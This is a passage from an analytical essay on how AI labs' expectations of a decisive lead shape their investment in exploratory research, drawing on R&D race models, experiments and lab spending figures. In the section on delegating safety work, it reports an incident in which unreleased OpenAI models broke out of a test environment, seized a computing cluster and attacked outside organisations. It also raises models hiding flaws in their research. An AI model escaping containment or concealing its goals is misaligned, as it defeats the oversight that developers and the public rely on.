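| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 44% | 28% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 23% |
| 9 | 10% | 37% | 20% |

With three rivals, the lab could accept the worse average without reducing its chance of winning, and with four, accepting it would improve that chance. Frontier labs could realistically face three or four rivals. In the earlier example about finishing dates, adding a rival certain to finish in year 3 would effectively put the lab behind. The project that is usually half a year early could then never win, but the long shot would still win 25 percent of the time.

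Variability helps a lab only if it wants to come first. March notes that it hurts competitors who mainly want to avoid a low position. In the table's example with four rivals, the more variable project doubles the chance of finishing first, but it also doubles the chance of finishing last, from 20 to 40 percent. So a lab should favor variability if it thinks the winner will take everything, and avoid it if it thinks only the weakest company will go bankrupt. With five labs, the winner's gain and the loser's ruin therefore have opposite effects on risky research, although with only two labs they can create the same prize gap and the same incentive to hurry.

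The way a lab organises its research can make its results less variable, even if nobody chooses a safer project. March argues that experience and standard methods usually make performance more reliable, which can raise the average but reduce the chance of an exceptional result. Close coordination has a similar effect. Several independent projects may do worse on average than one coordinated effort, but there may be a better chance that one of them beats every competitor. By this argument, a lab that concentrates its chips and staff on one large training run may be reducing its chance of coming first.

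March also expects risk-taking to spread. If weaker competitors accept a lower average in exchange for a better chance of an exceptional result, stronger ones have to do the same, or they will lose too often to a competitor that gets lucky. But this assumes that competitors can choose how variable their results are, and that they care mostly about finishing near the top.

### Why followers gamble

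A lab that is behind has less to lose by taking risks. If the rival is again certain to finish in year 4 and a follower's safe project would finish in year 5, the safe project never wins. A long shot that has a 25 percent chance of finishing in year 2 and otherwise finishes in year 6 also takes five years on average, but it raises the follower's chance of winning from zero to 25 percent. By contrast, the level lab's long shot lowered its chance of winning by 25 percentage points. A larger prize increases both the loss and the gain, so belief in decisive advantage could push level labs toward safe projects and followers toward long shots.

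In some models of R&D races, the firm that is behind takes more risk. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (Park, 1987) models two firms racing through two stages of innovation. The leader invests more than the follower, and both compete harder in the second stage. If two paths require the same effort on average, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier one. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safer path and the follower chooses the riskier one in a race with no fixed end.

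A follower may also turn to unusual methods because conventional ones become too expensive. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) gives two firms a choice between a "standard" technology, which usually succeeds, and a "crazy" one, which rarely does. As the follower falls further behind, the standard technology costs it more, while the cost of the crazy one stays the same. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy technology. A small AI lab that cannot afford the chips to match the largest language models is in a similar position if it can test a new architecture cheaply.

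The follower can also give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* argues that a firm even slightly behind will drop out unless it has some hope of becoming the favourite. Belief in decisive advantage then encourages a follower to explore only if it sees a method that could put it ahead. If it thinks progress depends on scale alone, the same belief is a reason to leave the race, sell to the leaders or invest in them. Microsoft and Amazon, which have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, have partly hedged this way.

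Followers have a further reason to choose different methods from the leader's, even if those methods are no riskier. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets and a choice of two paths. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, while success on one path is independent of success on the other. Suppose the better path gives a firm a 50 percent chance of moving forward one step and the other path gives it a 40 percent chance. If both firms take the better path, the gap between them never changes. If only the follower takes the other path, it has a 20 percent chance of gaining a step on the leader and a 30 percent chance of losing one.

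A follower that is far behind has little to lose from falling back another step, so it may accept those odds. The leader tries to take the same path as the follower, much as the leading boat in a two-boat race copies its opponent's turns. Neither firm can see the other's choice in advance, so both choose partly at random. Cabral finds that the leader picks the better path more often than the follower does, so the gap grows on average. The follower has a chance of catching up through unusual research, but is more likely to lose a step than to gain one.

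This result holds when the two paths are nearly equally promising. If one is much better, both firms take it, which may be why leading labs are all scaling language models. Cabral also warns that the two-firm assumption is important, since a leader with several rivals cannot copy all of them at once. He expects that the leader would find it easier to stay ahead if it could see what the follower was trying before making its own choice, so a follower with an unusual method has a strong reason to keep it secret.

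Leads among the largest AI labs have lasted only months, so each lab has recently both led and trailed. Being a few months behind probably doesn't justify a desperate gamble, because an ordinary improvement could put the lab back in first place. New companies start much further behind, which gives them a clearer reason to bet on new methods.

### An experiment on racing and risk

In the models, firms gamble when it improves their odds. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a race in practice. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 more points per round, whatever the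 rival did.

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it took nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

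Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The results behind the paper's title come from this exploratory analysis, so they need a new experiment to confirm them.

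Players responded most clearly to their rivals' choices. When players were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

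The rules may also explain part of the pattern. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the extra 1.4 points per round. Players who were behind may have been earning what they could instead of trying to catch up.

The risky choice in this experiment was unsafe speed, not exploration. The unsafe option always moved a player forward faster, and the danger came only at the end, whereas a long shot in research usually leaves a lab further behind. The prize stayed at 100 points throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a larger prize makes people gamble more. It does suggest that lab leaders might respond more to a rival's latest move than to a calculation of long-term risk.

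### Copying a rival's approach

A lab can take large risks and still do the same thing as everyone else, as when several labs bet billions on the same untested way of scaling. Why labs choose similar research therefore needs a separate explanation from why they take risks. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that when a firm moves away from its rival's approach, the two are less likely to fail together, so the rival is more likely to succeed if the first firm fails. This benefits both the rival and society, but the first firm ignores that benefit and stays closer to its rival's approach than is best for society.

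Suppose the best-known method has a 40 percent chance of working, and two labs that both use it will succeed or fail together. Another method has a 20 percent chance, independent of the first. If both labs succeed, they split the prize equally. If both use the best-known method, each can expect 20 percent of the prize. A lab that switches can expect only 16 percent, so neither does. Yet if one switched, the chance that at least one lab succeeds would rise from 40 to 52 percent, and the lab that stayed could expect 36 percent of the prize. Neither lab will switch unless the other method has at least a 25 percent chance of working.

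Belief in decisive advantage might lower that threshold. A lab may expect that if two labs succeed together, neither will gain a decisive lead and each will earn only a tenth of what a sole winner would. It should then switch to any alternative with more than about a 6 percent chance of success. Dasgupta and Maskin's equations for projects that either succeed or fail also imply that the tendency to choose overly similar projects shrinks as succeeding alone becomes more valuable compared with succeeding together.

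But a lab has a strong reason to choose a different approach from its rival only if a near tie destroys the advantage. If the lab that finished slightly earlier still took everything, each lab would again expect half of the prize from a shared success, and the threshold would return to 25 percent. High contest sensitivity therefore removes some of the pressure on labs to choose different approaches.

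The cost of unusual research also matters. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that unusual strategies cost more, for example in materials. Without that cost or some other disadvantage, they find that firms and society would both want projects to be as different as possible. In Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's model, neither firms nor society cares about similarity for its own sake. In both models, the race makes projects too similar only if something else makes the unusual approach less attractive. In AI, the obvious disadvantage of an unusual approach is that labs already have chips, software and trained staff suited to language models.

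Letina also finds that fiercer competition makes firms spread out across different approaches. In the model, a firm can develop any number of approaches, only one of which will work, and a firm without the successful innovation cannot compete with firms that have it. The approaches are equally likely to work, but some cost more. Several firms develop the cheap ones, fewer develop the more expensive ones, and none develop the most expensive.

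Suppose each approach has a 10 percent chance of being the right one. A firm earns 100 if it alone has the innovation, 30 if it shares it with one rival, and 20 if nobody has it. The firm will develop an approach nobody else is pursuing if doing so costs less than 8, and copy a rival's approach if that costs less than 3. Fiercer competition might halve the two lower profits, to 15 and 10, without changing the 100 a firm earns when it alone has the innovation. The firm will then pay up to 9 for an approach of its own but only 1.5 to copy a rival's, so firms will try a wider variety of approaches and duplicate each other's work less.

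A lab that expects to earn almost nothing unless it alone succeeds is in a similar position, so this belief should lead it to avoid its rivals' methods. However, the labs do not think all methods are equally likely to work. If they consider scaling far more promising than anything else, Letina's result gives little reason to expect them to abandon it. Letina also finds that firms in many markets develop fewer approaches than would be best for society, and suggests subsidizing projects with high costs and high potential payoffs.

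High technical risk can lead firms to pursue the same target. *Market and Technical Risk in R&D* (Gerlach, Roende and Stahl) studies firms that can aim at the same part of a market or at different parts. If two firms each have a 90 percent chance of success, both will succeed 81 percent of the time and have to compete for the same customers. If each has a 10 percent chance, both will succeed only 1 percent of the time. Firms with risky technologies can therefore all pursue the most valuable part of the market, since they are unlikely to have to compete there. They may also pursue the same goal with different technologies. By this logic, labs could explore different architectures while all trying to build an automated researcher.

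*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) explains why research may lack variety even without a race for first place. One technology is in use today, and another may replace it later. A scientist who improves the current technology earns money immediately, but if the scientist improves the alternative, somebody else may have built a better version by the time anyone can sell it.

In Acemoglu's simplest example, a scientist divides time between the two technologies. Suppose the alternative has a 50 percent chance of replacing the current technology, each improvement doubles a technology's quality, and the chance of improving a technology equals the square root of the share of time spent on it. The table shows how much time the scientist spends on the alternative, depending on how likely others are to build on the scientist's work before the next period's sales.

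| Chance that others improve on the work | Scientist's time on the alternative | Time that would be best for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 16% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 19% |

As later improvements become more likely, the alternative becomes more valuable to society, because others will build on the scientist's work, but less valuable to the scientist, who earns nothing from those improvements. Rapid progress in AI could therefore discourage work on new paradigms, whatever labs believe about winning. Belief in decisive advantage might even encourage it, since a lab confident of staying ahead would expect to make the later improvements itself.

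Acemoglu suggests that disagreement among researchers is a partial remedy. Some work on an unpopular technology because they are better at it, enjoy it or are unusually optimistic about its future. Their choices may not maximise profit, but they make research more varied and can speed up economic growth. Tworek's preference for riskier research might have made OpenAI's research more varied if the company had given him the resources he asked for.

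## How the time a lab expects to have changes the value of exploring

Much of the value of a new architecture or training method comes from the months or years of faster research after it works. Belief in decisive advantage can lead a lab to expect the race to end soon, leaving less time to benefit from that faster research. The same project is then worth less to the lab, even if no rival is working on anything similar.

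### A rule for when exploration pays

Suppose a lab measures progress in months of research at its ordinary pace. An exploratory project takes up a share s of its research for m months, which costs s × m months of progress. With probability p, the project succeeds and speeds up all later research by a fraction g. If only the next T months count, the project pays on average when

p × g × (T − m) > s × m.

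A project might take 10 percent of a lab's research effort for 12 months and have a 10 percent chance of making later research 50 percent faster. The lab gives up 1.2 months of progress to run it. Each month after the project ends brings an expected 0.05 months of extra progress, so the lab needs 24 such months to make up for that. The project therefore breaks even if the lab has 36 months in total. With 24 months, the lab loses 0.6 months of progress on average, and with five years it gains 1.2 months.

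The break-even horizon is m × (1 + s/(p × g)) and rises in proportion to the project's length. With the same odds, payoff and share of research, a one-month project breaks even at three months, while a five-year project needs 15 years. A lower chance of success doesn't lengthen the horizon if the payoff is proportionally larger, so a 5 percent chance of doubling the pace of research is worth as much as a 10 percent chance of speeding it up by half. A close deadline therefore counts against a long interpretability programme much more than against an unusual idea that the lab can test quickly.

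Belief in decisive advantage can shorten the time a lab expects to have for useful research, because research finished after one lab gains the advantage can't change who wins. From then on, further progress earns the losers little, and the winner has plenty of time to explore. But the belief shortens the time a lab expects to have only if its leaders think that moment is close. A leader who expects some lab to gain a decisive advantage in 2050 has nearly as much reason to explore today as one who expects that no lab ever will.

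*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, by the think tank IFP (2026), cites statements by the leadership of OpenAI and Anthropic that put the full automation of AI research at 2028. It also cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. At the end of 2026, those dates are one or two years away and about five years away, so the example project is worthwhile only under the METR forecast. Neither is a forecast of when a lab will win, though.

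Uncertainty about the date makes exploration a little more attractive. If the race has the same chance of ending each month while it lasts, the example project breaks even when the average wait is about 30 months instead of 36, because the race sometimes lasts much longer than average.

A leader may also doubt that there is a deadline. Suppose the race will end in either 24 months or ten years. The project loses 0.6 months of progress in the first case and gains 4.2 in the second, so its expected gain is positive if the leader is less than 87.5 percent sure of the early date. This assumes that a month of progress is equally valuable in both cases. If the early date comes with an enormous prize, a month of progress before it might be worth seven times as much to the lab, and a 50 percent chance of the early date would then reduce the expected gain to zero. So the prize gap can affect the decision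 even when the leader's beliefs about dates stay the same.

### Deadlines in drug research and science

Drug patents can help separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of a race. Firms usually file a patent before they begin clinical trials, so each year of testing uses up a year of protection. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compared research on different cancers. Trials that measure survival take longer when patients live longer. One trial of a treatment for metastatic prostate cancer took three years, while a trial for patients whose prostate cancer had not spread took 18.

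Budish and colleagues found that firms ran fewer trials for patients who live longer. Across all cancers, researchers ran roughly twice as many trials for metastatic disease as for disease that had not spread. The pattern was weaker in publicly funded trials, which depend less on patents. They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because slow trials were neglected.

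Blood cancers were an exception, as longer survival did not reduce research on them. Doctors can tell from blood counts whether a treatment is working, and regulators accept this evidence, so a trial can finish early even if the patients live for decades. A deadline seems to discourage research less when researchers have a reliable early sign of success.

An early sign would help an AI lab in the same way. Suppose a three-month pilot, using 2 percent of the lab's research, could show for certain whether the example project would succeed. The lab would then run the full 12-month project only one time in ten. On average, it would give up 0.18 months of progress instead of 1.2, and its break-even horizon would fall from 36 months to less than 19. Small-scale tests of a new architecture work somewhat like this, although an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A lab has no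 comparable test for whether years of interpretability research will produce a usable explanation of a frontier model.

Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) explains why a lab that wants its staff to explore also has to tolerate failure. Suppose a familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40 percent chance of being one that succeeds 90 percent of the time, and otherwise it succeeds only 10 percent of the time. A researcher with one attempt should use the familiar method, because the new one succeeds only 42 percent of the time on average. A researcher with two attempts should try the new method first, then repeat it if it works or return to the familiar one if it doesn't. This yields 1.04 successes on average, compared with 1 from using the familiar method twice.

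A manager who rewards success on the first attempt will push researchers back to familiar methods. In Manso's theory, the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. A lab that expects the race to end in two years will find it hard to promise this, because success may come too late to be worth rewarding.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested the theory in *Incentives and Creativity* by comparing 73 biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 similarly accomplished biologists who relied mostly on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute funds people instead of specific projects, gives them five years at a time and is lenient at the first review. NIH grants are shorter and require detailed plans. Judged against the comparison group, the institute's biologists produced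 about twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 percent as expected, and 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before.

More hits and more flops are consistent with the biologists taking larger risks. But the institute also gave them more money, and it may have picked people who were about to do their best work. The study therefore supports long horizons and tolerance of failure together, but it doesn't show how much the extra years contributed.

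### Leaving the work to AI

A lab that expects AI to take over much of its research has a separate reason to put off slow projects. Suppose that in a year, AI assistance can cut the 12-month project to three months. A lab with a 24-month horizon loses 0.6 months of progress on average if it starts now. If it waits, the project sets the lab back only 0.3 months and ends after 15 months, which leaves nine months to benefit from a success. On average, the lab then gains 0.15 months. The table shows the same choice at longer horizons, including what happens if the lab waits and the assistance never comes.

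| Horizon | Start now | Wait, and AI helps | Wait, and AI doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | −0.6 | +0.15 | 0 (lab drops the project) |
| 36 months | 0 | +0.75 | 0 (lab drops the project) |
| 60 months | +1.2 | +1.95 | +0.6 |
| 120 months | +4.2 | +4.95 | +3.6 |

If the assistance is certain to come, waiting is better by 0.75 months at every horizon. The lab gets its result three months later, which reduces the result's value by 0.15 months, but it saves 0.9 months of research. So a lab that doesn't believe in decisive advantage should wait too. The horizon matters when the lab is unsure about the assistance. With five years or more, the lab should wait only if it thinks the chance of help is above about 44 percent. With two years, starting now is a net loss whether or not help comes, so the lab should wait however small the chance.

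These figures assume that AI speeds up the exploratory project but leaves ordinary research at its old pace. If AI makes all research four times as fast after the first year, the lab with a 24-month horizon should start now. Starting now gains it 1.2 months of progress at today's pace, compared with 0.6 if it waits, because success would multiply a much faster rate of progress and each month of delay therefore loses more. If the deadline is a level of capability instead of a date, faster research brings it closer, and neither starting now nor waiting produces a net gain.

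Labs have planned for years to hand safety work to AI. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Anthropic has since built a system in which copies of its Claude model work in parallel on a research problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. IFP reports that on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar time.

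Anthropic's stated reason for building its system differs from the argument for waiting. It says human researchers are the bottleneck, and it wants to give the system well-specified problems so that people can spend their time on "vaguer, riskier bets". If they do, automation would increase exploratory research now. But Anthropic could instead use the freed time to work on its next model.

Economists treat the right to invest later as a real option, which is valuable because a firm can learn more before spending money it cannot get back. *Strategic delay in a real options model of R&D competition* (Weeds, 2000) studies two firms in a winner-take-all patent race and finds that competition reduces the value of waiting in some cases, because a rival may take the prize first. In other cases, both firms wait longer than a single firm would, because each fears that investing would provoke its rival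 into a race. Two labs could similarly leave an expensive new architecture alone because neither wants to show the other that it is worth pursuing. This fear does not apply to a cheap experiment that a lab can keep secret.

### How well AI did research in 2026

The case for waiting depends on how much research AI will soon be able to do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research judgment, the ability to design experiments and learn from the results. Twenty models and 24 human experts worked on eight AI research problems, with at least two experts on each problem. Every participant described experiments to the same AI coding agent, which ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours.

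Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert on each problem, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it doubled every 14 months. The quality of their final results, however, has doubled about every 15 months throughout both periods.

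To see whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 submissions. None had a component missing from the published literature, and a search of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs found no new components either. The models mostly tuned or combined known recipes. The experts did too, and their submissions also contained nothing wholly new, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention to be worthwhile. The test also did not cover choosing which problem to work on.

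Every problem in the main test had a clear score that the models could check as they worked. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in a variant of four problems, and the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. Interpretability researchers usually work without an agreed score, so the headline figure probably overstates how much AI could speed up their work.

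AI does worse at proposing research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from papers available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. But this measure rewards predicting what people will do, so it would penalise a good idea that nobody else had.

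Progress on narrower tasks has been fast. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports results from a test of whether AI can improve another model through further training. The best score rose from 9.9 percent in September 2025 to 44.7 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

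It is less clear that AI has sped up the field as a whole. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compiled records for seven problems in making algorithms more efficient, such as training a small language model quickly, and found no clear acceleration, even though AI had contributed to two of the seven. It did find a marked change in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, where a person or program can often check a result quickly.

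Google DeepMind's accounts of AI's role in its research seem to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. At the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next models.

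Both accounts could be true if improvements have become harder to find and the lab now needs AI's help just to keep up its earlier pace. The lab also had reason to sound reassuring in a safety report and impressive in an interview. Either way, a lab leader planning in late 2026 could reasonably expect AI to help substantially with well-defined experiments within a year, but could only guess whether it would help choose a new paradigm.

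### When waiting fails

Scarce compute can make it not worthwhile to delay a project until AI can speed it up. With a 24-month horizon and a one-year wait, the delayed project is worthwhile only if AI cuts it from 12 months to less than four. If experiments limited by compute take up half of the original time, the project still takes at least six months, and the lab loses at least 0.3 months by going ahead with it after the wait.

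AI that chooses better experiments could ease this constraint. At Opus 5.5's measured efficiency, six months of experiments would take about 2.6 months, and waiting would be worthwhile again. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models are getting better at predicting a result without running the experiment. But they measured both abilities on tasks that fit on one chip, and a new architecture's faults may appear only in a large training run. AI can also gain speed by using more compute. The system Clark describes passed a human benchmark for training models only in an extended version of the test, with more than 4,000 hours of chip time instead of the usual ten.

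The plan also fails if the lab needs the postponed work to trust its AI researchers. Interpretability might reveal whether a model is hiding a flaw in its research or pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. If the lab leaves interpretability to that model, it must rely on the model's work before it can check it. If the lab has people do this research instead, the project still takes 12 months after the wait and finishes exactly at the deadline, too late to help.

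Labs already have reason to worry about this. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a restricted test environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside organisations. Models' poor judgment is a problem even when they have no bad intentions. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a test made up of 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with their choices 77 percent of the time. The models tested agreed about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

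A lab can still delegate some work to AI researchers it distrusts, because people can check some results without trusting their source. For example, a person can test an AI researcher's explanation of one pattern inside a model by altering the pattern. It is harder to check that the AI researcher has found all the important patterns. So a lab could safely postpone some interpretability work, but it has a strong case for starting with research on how to check AI researchers.

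A lab may also never return to the exploratory research it postponed. If next year it again expects AI to become four times as fast, it will have the same reason to wait as it has today. And once AI systems are good at research, they will also be good at building the next model, so using them for anything else will set the lab back most just when the race may be closest. A statement backed by the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which Clark reprinted, says that companies are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, firms that trust each other too little never stop.

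The example project needs only a tenth of the lab's research capacity for three months, so the lab could finish it without stopping. The problem is more serious for work that must be done before the next model, such as checking whether the current one is safe to use as a researcher. IFP proposes setting thresholds in advance for how dangerous a lab's automated research can become, so that a lab that reaches them has an incentive to move people and compute to safety work or products. A lab could similarly commit itself to a postponed project by reserving chips for it now, though its leaders could still change their minds.

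### When faster search uses up a method

The deadline rule assumes that the familiar method keeps producing progress at the same pace. In *Search Speed and Theory Discovery*, Camuffo, Gambardella and Pignataro (2024) model a firm that divides its resources between finding inventions within its current approach and finding a new approach. Each approach contains a limited supply of inventions. A firm that searches faster uses them up sooner, so it turns to new approaches earlier and puts more resources into finding them. By this argument, a race that makes a lab scale up language models faster could also make it need a new approach sooner.

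Exploring may be worthwhile even on a short horizon if the familiar method is running out. Suppose progress from that method falls to half its former pace, while a successful new method would still raise progress to one and a half times the former pace. The example project then uses up 0.6 months of progress instead of 1.2, and success adds twice as much progress as before. The break-even horizon falls from 36 months to 18, so even a lab that expects the race to end in two years should start the project.

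Camuffo and colleagues looked for this pattern in the patents of American public firms from 1980 to 2021. They counted a firm as speeding up its search if it patented heavily in its existing fields one year and less the next, and they measured exploration by the range of technologies its patents covered. Both measures fell on average until around the turn of the century and then rose. The match is suggestive at best, because many other things changed over those decades, and a firm that lost interest in its old fields would also seem to be searching faster. The model also leaves out competition, so it doesn't account for the risk that a new approach will arrive too late.

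*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds competition between firms. In its model, firms invent by combining ideas, and distant ideas are harder to combine but yield larger advances. AI makes every combination easier, especially the distant ones. Because it also helps rivals, each winner keeps its monopoly for less time before another firm replaces it. Under certain conditions, automating a small part of research leads firms to attempt more radical inventions, but beyond some point further automation moves them back to incremental ones. A lab that expects a radical invention to give it a decisive advantage might keep pursuing one even then, because it doesn't expect a rival to replace it.

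The use of AI in science has been linked to both narrower and broader research. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research on papers published between 1980 and 2025, which found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by 4.6 percent. They also cite work on AlphaFold2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins that scientists had already mapped. With AlphaFold2's predictions, researchers could start work on neglected proteins immediately instead of first spending months or years finding their structures.

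## How labs fund new architectures and training methods

No frontier lab publishes what it spends on new architectures or training methods. Several have disclosed their total research spending, and outsiders have estimated how some of them divide their compute. The totals are large and growing fast, but most of the money could be going into improving the labs' existing models.

### What the research totals include

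Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on compute to serve customers and $5 billion on compute for research and development. About a tenth of the $5 billion paid for final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The other $4.5 billion was about two thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending.

These figures are rough. They come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Outsiders also don't know how OpenAI separates "training" from "research" in its accounts, which is why Epoch AI added the two together.

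Two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent most of their research compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents that the two labs published before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure fits the prediction that followers spend a smaller share on experiments because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work, but Z.ai's doesn't. Without its video models, MiniMax's figure also falls to about 12 percent.

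Exploration probably accounts for a minority of labs' experiments. Before a lab commits to a large training run, it trains small versions of the same design with different settings, measures how performance improves with size, and uses the trend to predict how well the full model will perform. In March's terms this is exploitation, because it makes the result of a known method more certain. The same $4.5 billion also covers synthetic data, which is text that existing models produce for training new ones, and models that OpenAI trained but never released.

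A test of a new architecture would fall into the same category, so the $4.5 billion is only an upper limit on OpenAI's spending on exploratory compute. OpenAI spent about $225 million on new paradigms if they received 5 percent of that total, and about $2.25 billion if they received half.

More recent accounts have the same gap. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* cites OpenAI's audited accounts, which put research and development at $7.8 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, including costs other than compute. Research fell from 63 to 56 percent of total costs because spending on sales and marketing grew fivefold. But a smaller share of a growing budget can still be more money. If OpenAI had cut exploratory work from 10 to 5 percent of its research budget, its spending on that work would still have risen from $780 million to about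 $960 million.

Anthropic's accounts are even less informative about research. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the company spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. That figure covers both research and serving customers, and it also rises when chips become more expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts spending for the first half at $8.9 billion. Anthropic spent more than that, $9.9 billion, in the third quarter alone, and it attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

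A shortage of money does not limit exploration, at least at Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Chips are harder to get. Fortune (2026) reports that the established labs often complain that they lack the data centre capacity for blue-sky research, so an unusual project has to compete with the next model for chips even at a company with plenty of cash.

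### Microsoft, Meta and Google

*The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026) recounts how Microsoft closed one of its exploratory groups in 2026. Langford and several colleagues had set up the group within Microsoft Research in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and it grew to about 50 people. They organised it because other research groups had so much support that one person with a clever idea would probably finish late, and without comparisons strong enough to convince anyone that the idea worked. Competition had therefore made exploratory research more expensive before anyone at Microsoft tried to cut it.

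Much of the group's work was on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some of its researchers in New York worked on new training methods and changes to the transformer. One such change, the Full Bandwidth Transformer, uses recursion to make a model more capable without making it larger. Langford cites experiments by the Chinese company ByteDance suggesting that a variant might match a model twice as large, which would greatly reduce the cost of both training and use.

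In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, the much larger division that builds the company's own models. Langford describes the division's philosophy as scaling and "aggressively not research". He agrees with the division that bigger models make better predictions and that the returns to scale are far more predictable than the returns to research. But he thinks giving up innovation altogether is short-sighted. He left, and the rest of the group's founding leaders seem to have reached the same conclusion.

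Langford lost this dispute, so his description of the winners may be unfair. He concedes that a merger could have concentrated effort, and he knew of at least four separate attempts within the company to build software for making models. Concentrating effort also fits Microsoft's public aims. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company wanted to become self-sufficient in AI, which requires a competitive model of its own.

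A group of 50 people costs a company like Microsoft very little. Suppose its work takes 1 percent of the company's research effort for two years and has a 5 percent chance of doubling the pace of all later research. By the break-even rule for exploration under a deadline, the group is worth funding if the race lasts at least 29 months, only five months longer than the project. Fear of a rival's decisive lead would therefore justify closing the group only if the leader expected that lead very soon. Langford's explanation is that scaling is more predictable. March described the same bias toward predictable work in organisations that face no race.

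Meta's exploratory lab, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), was larger. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded it in 2013. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision. The following month Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reported that LeCun, who had clashed with Meta's leaders over the direction of research, was leaving to found a company.

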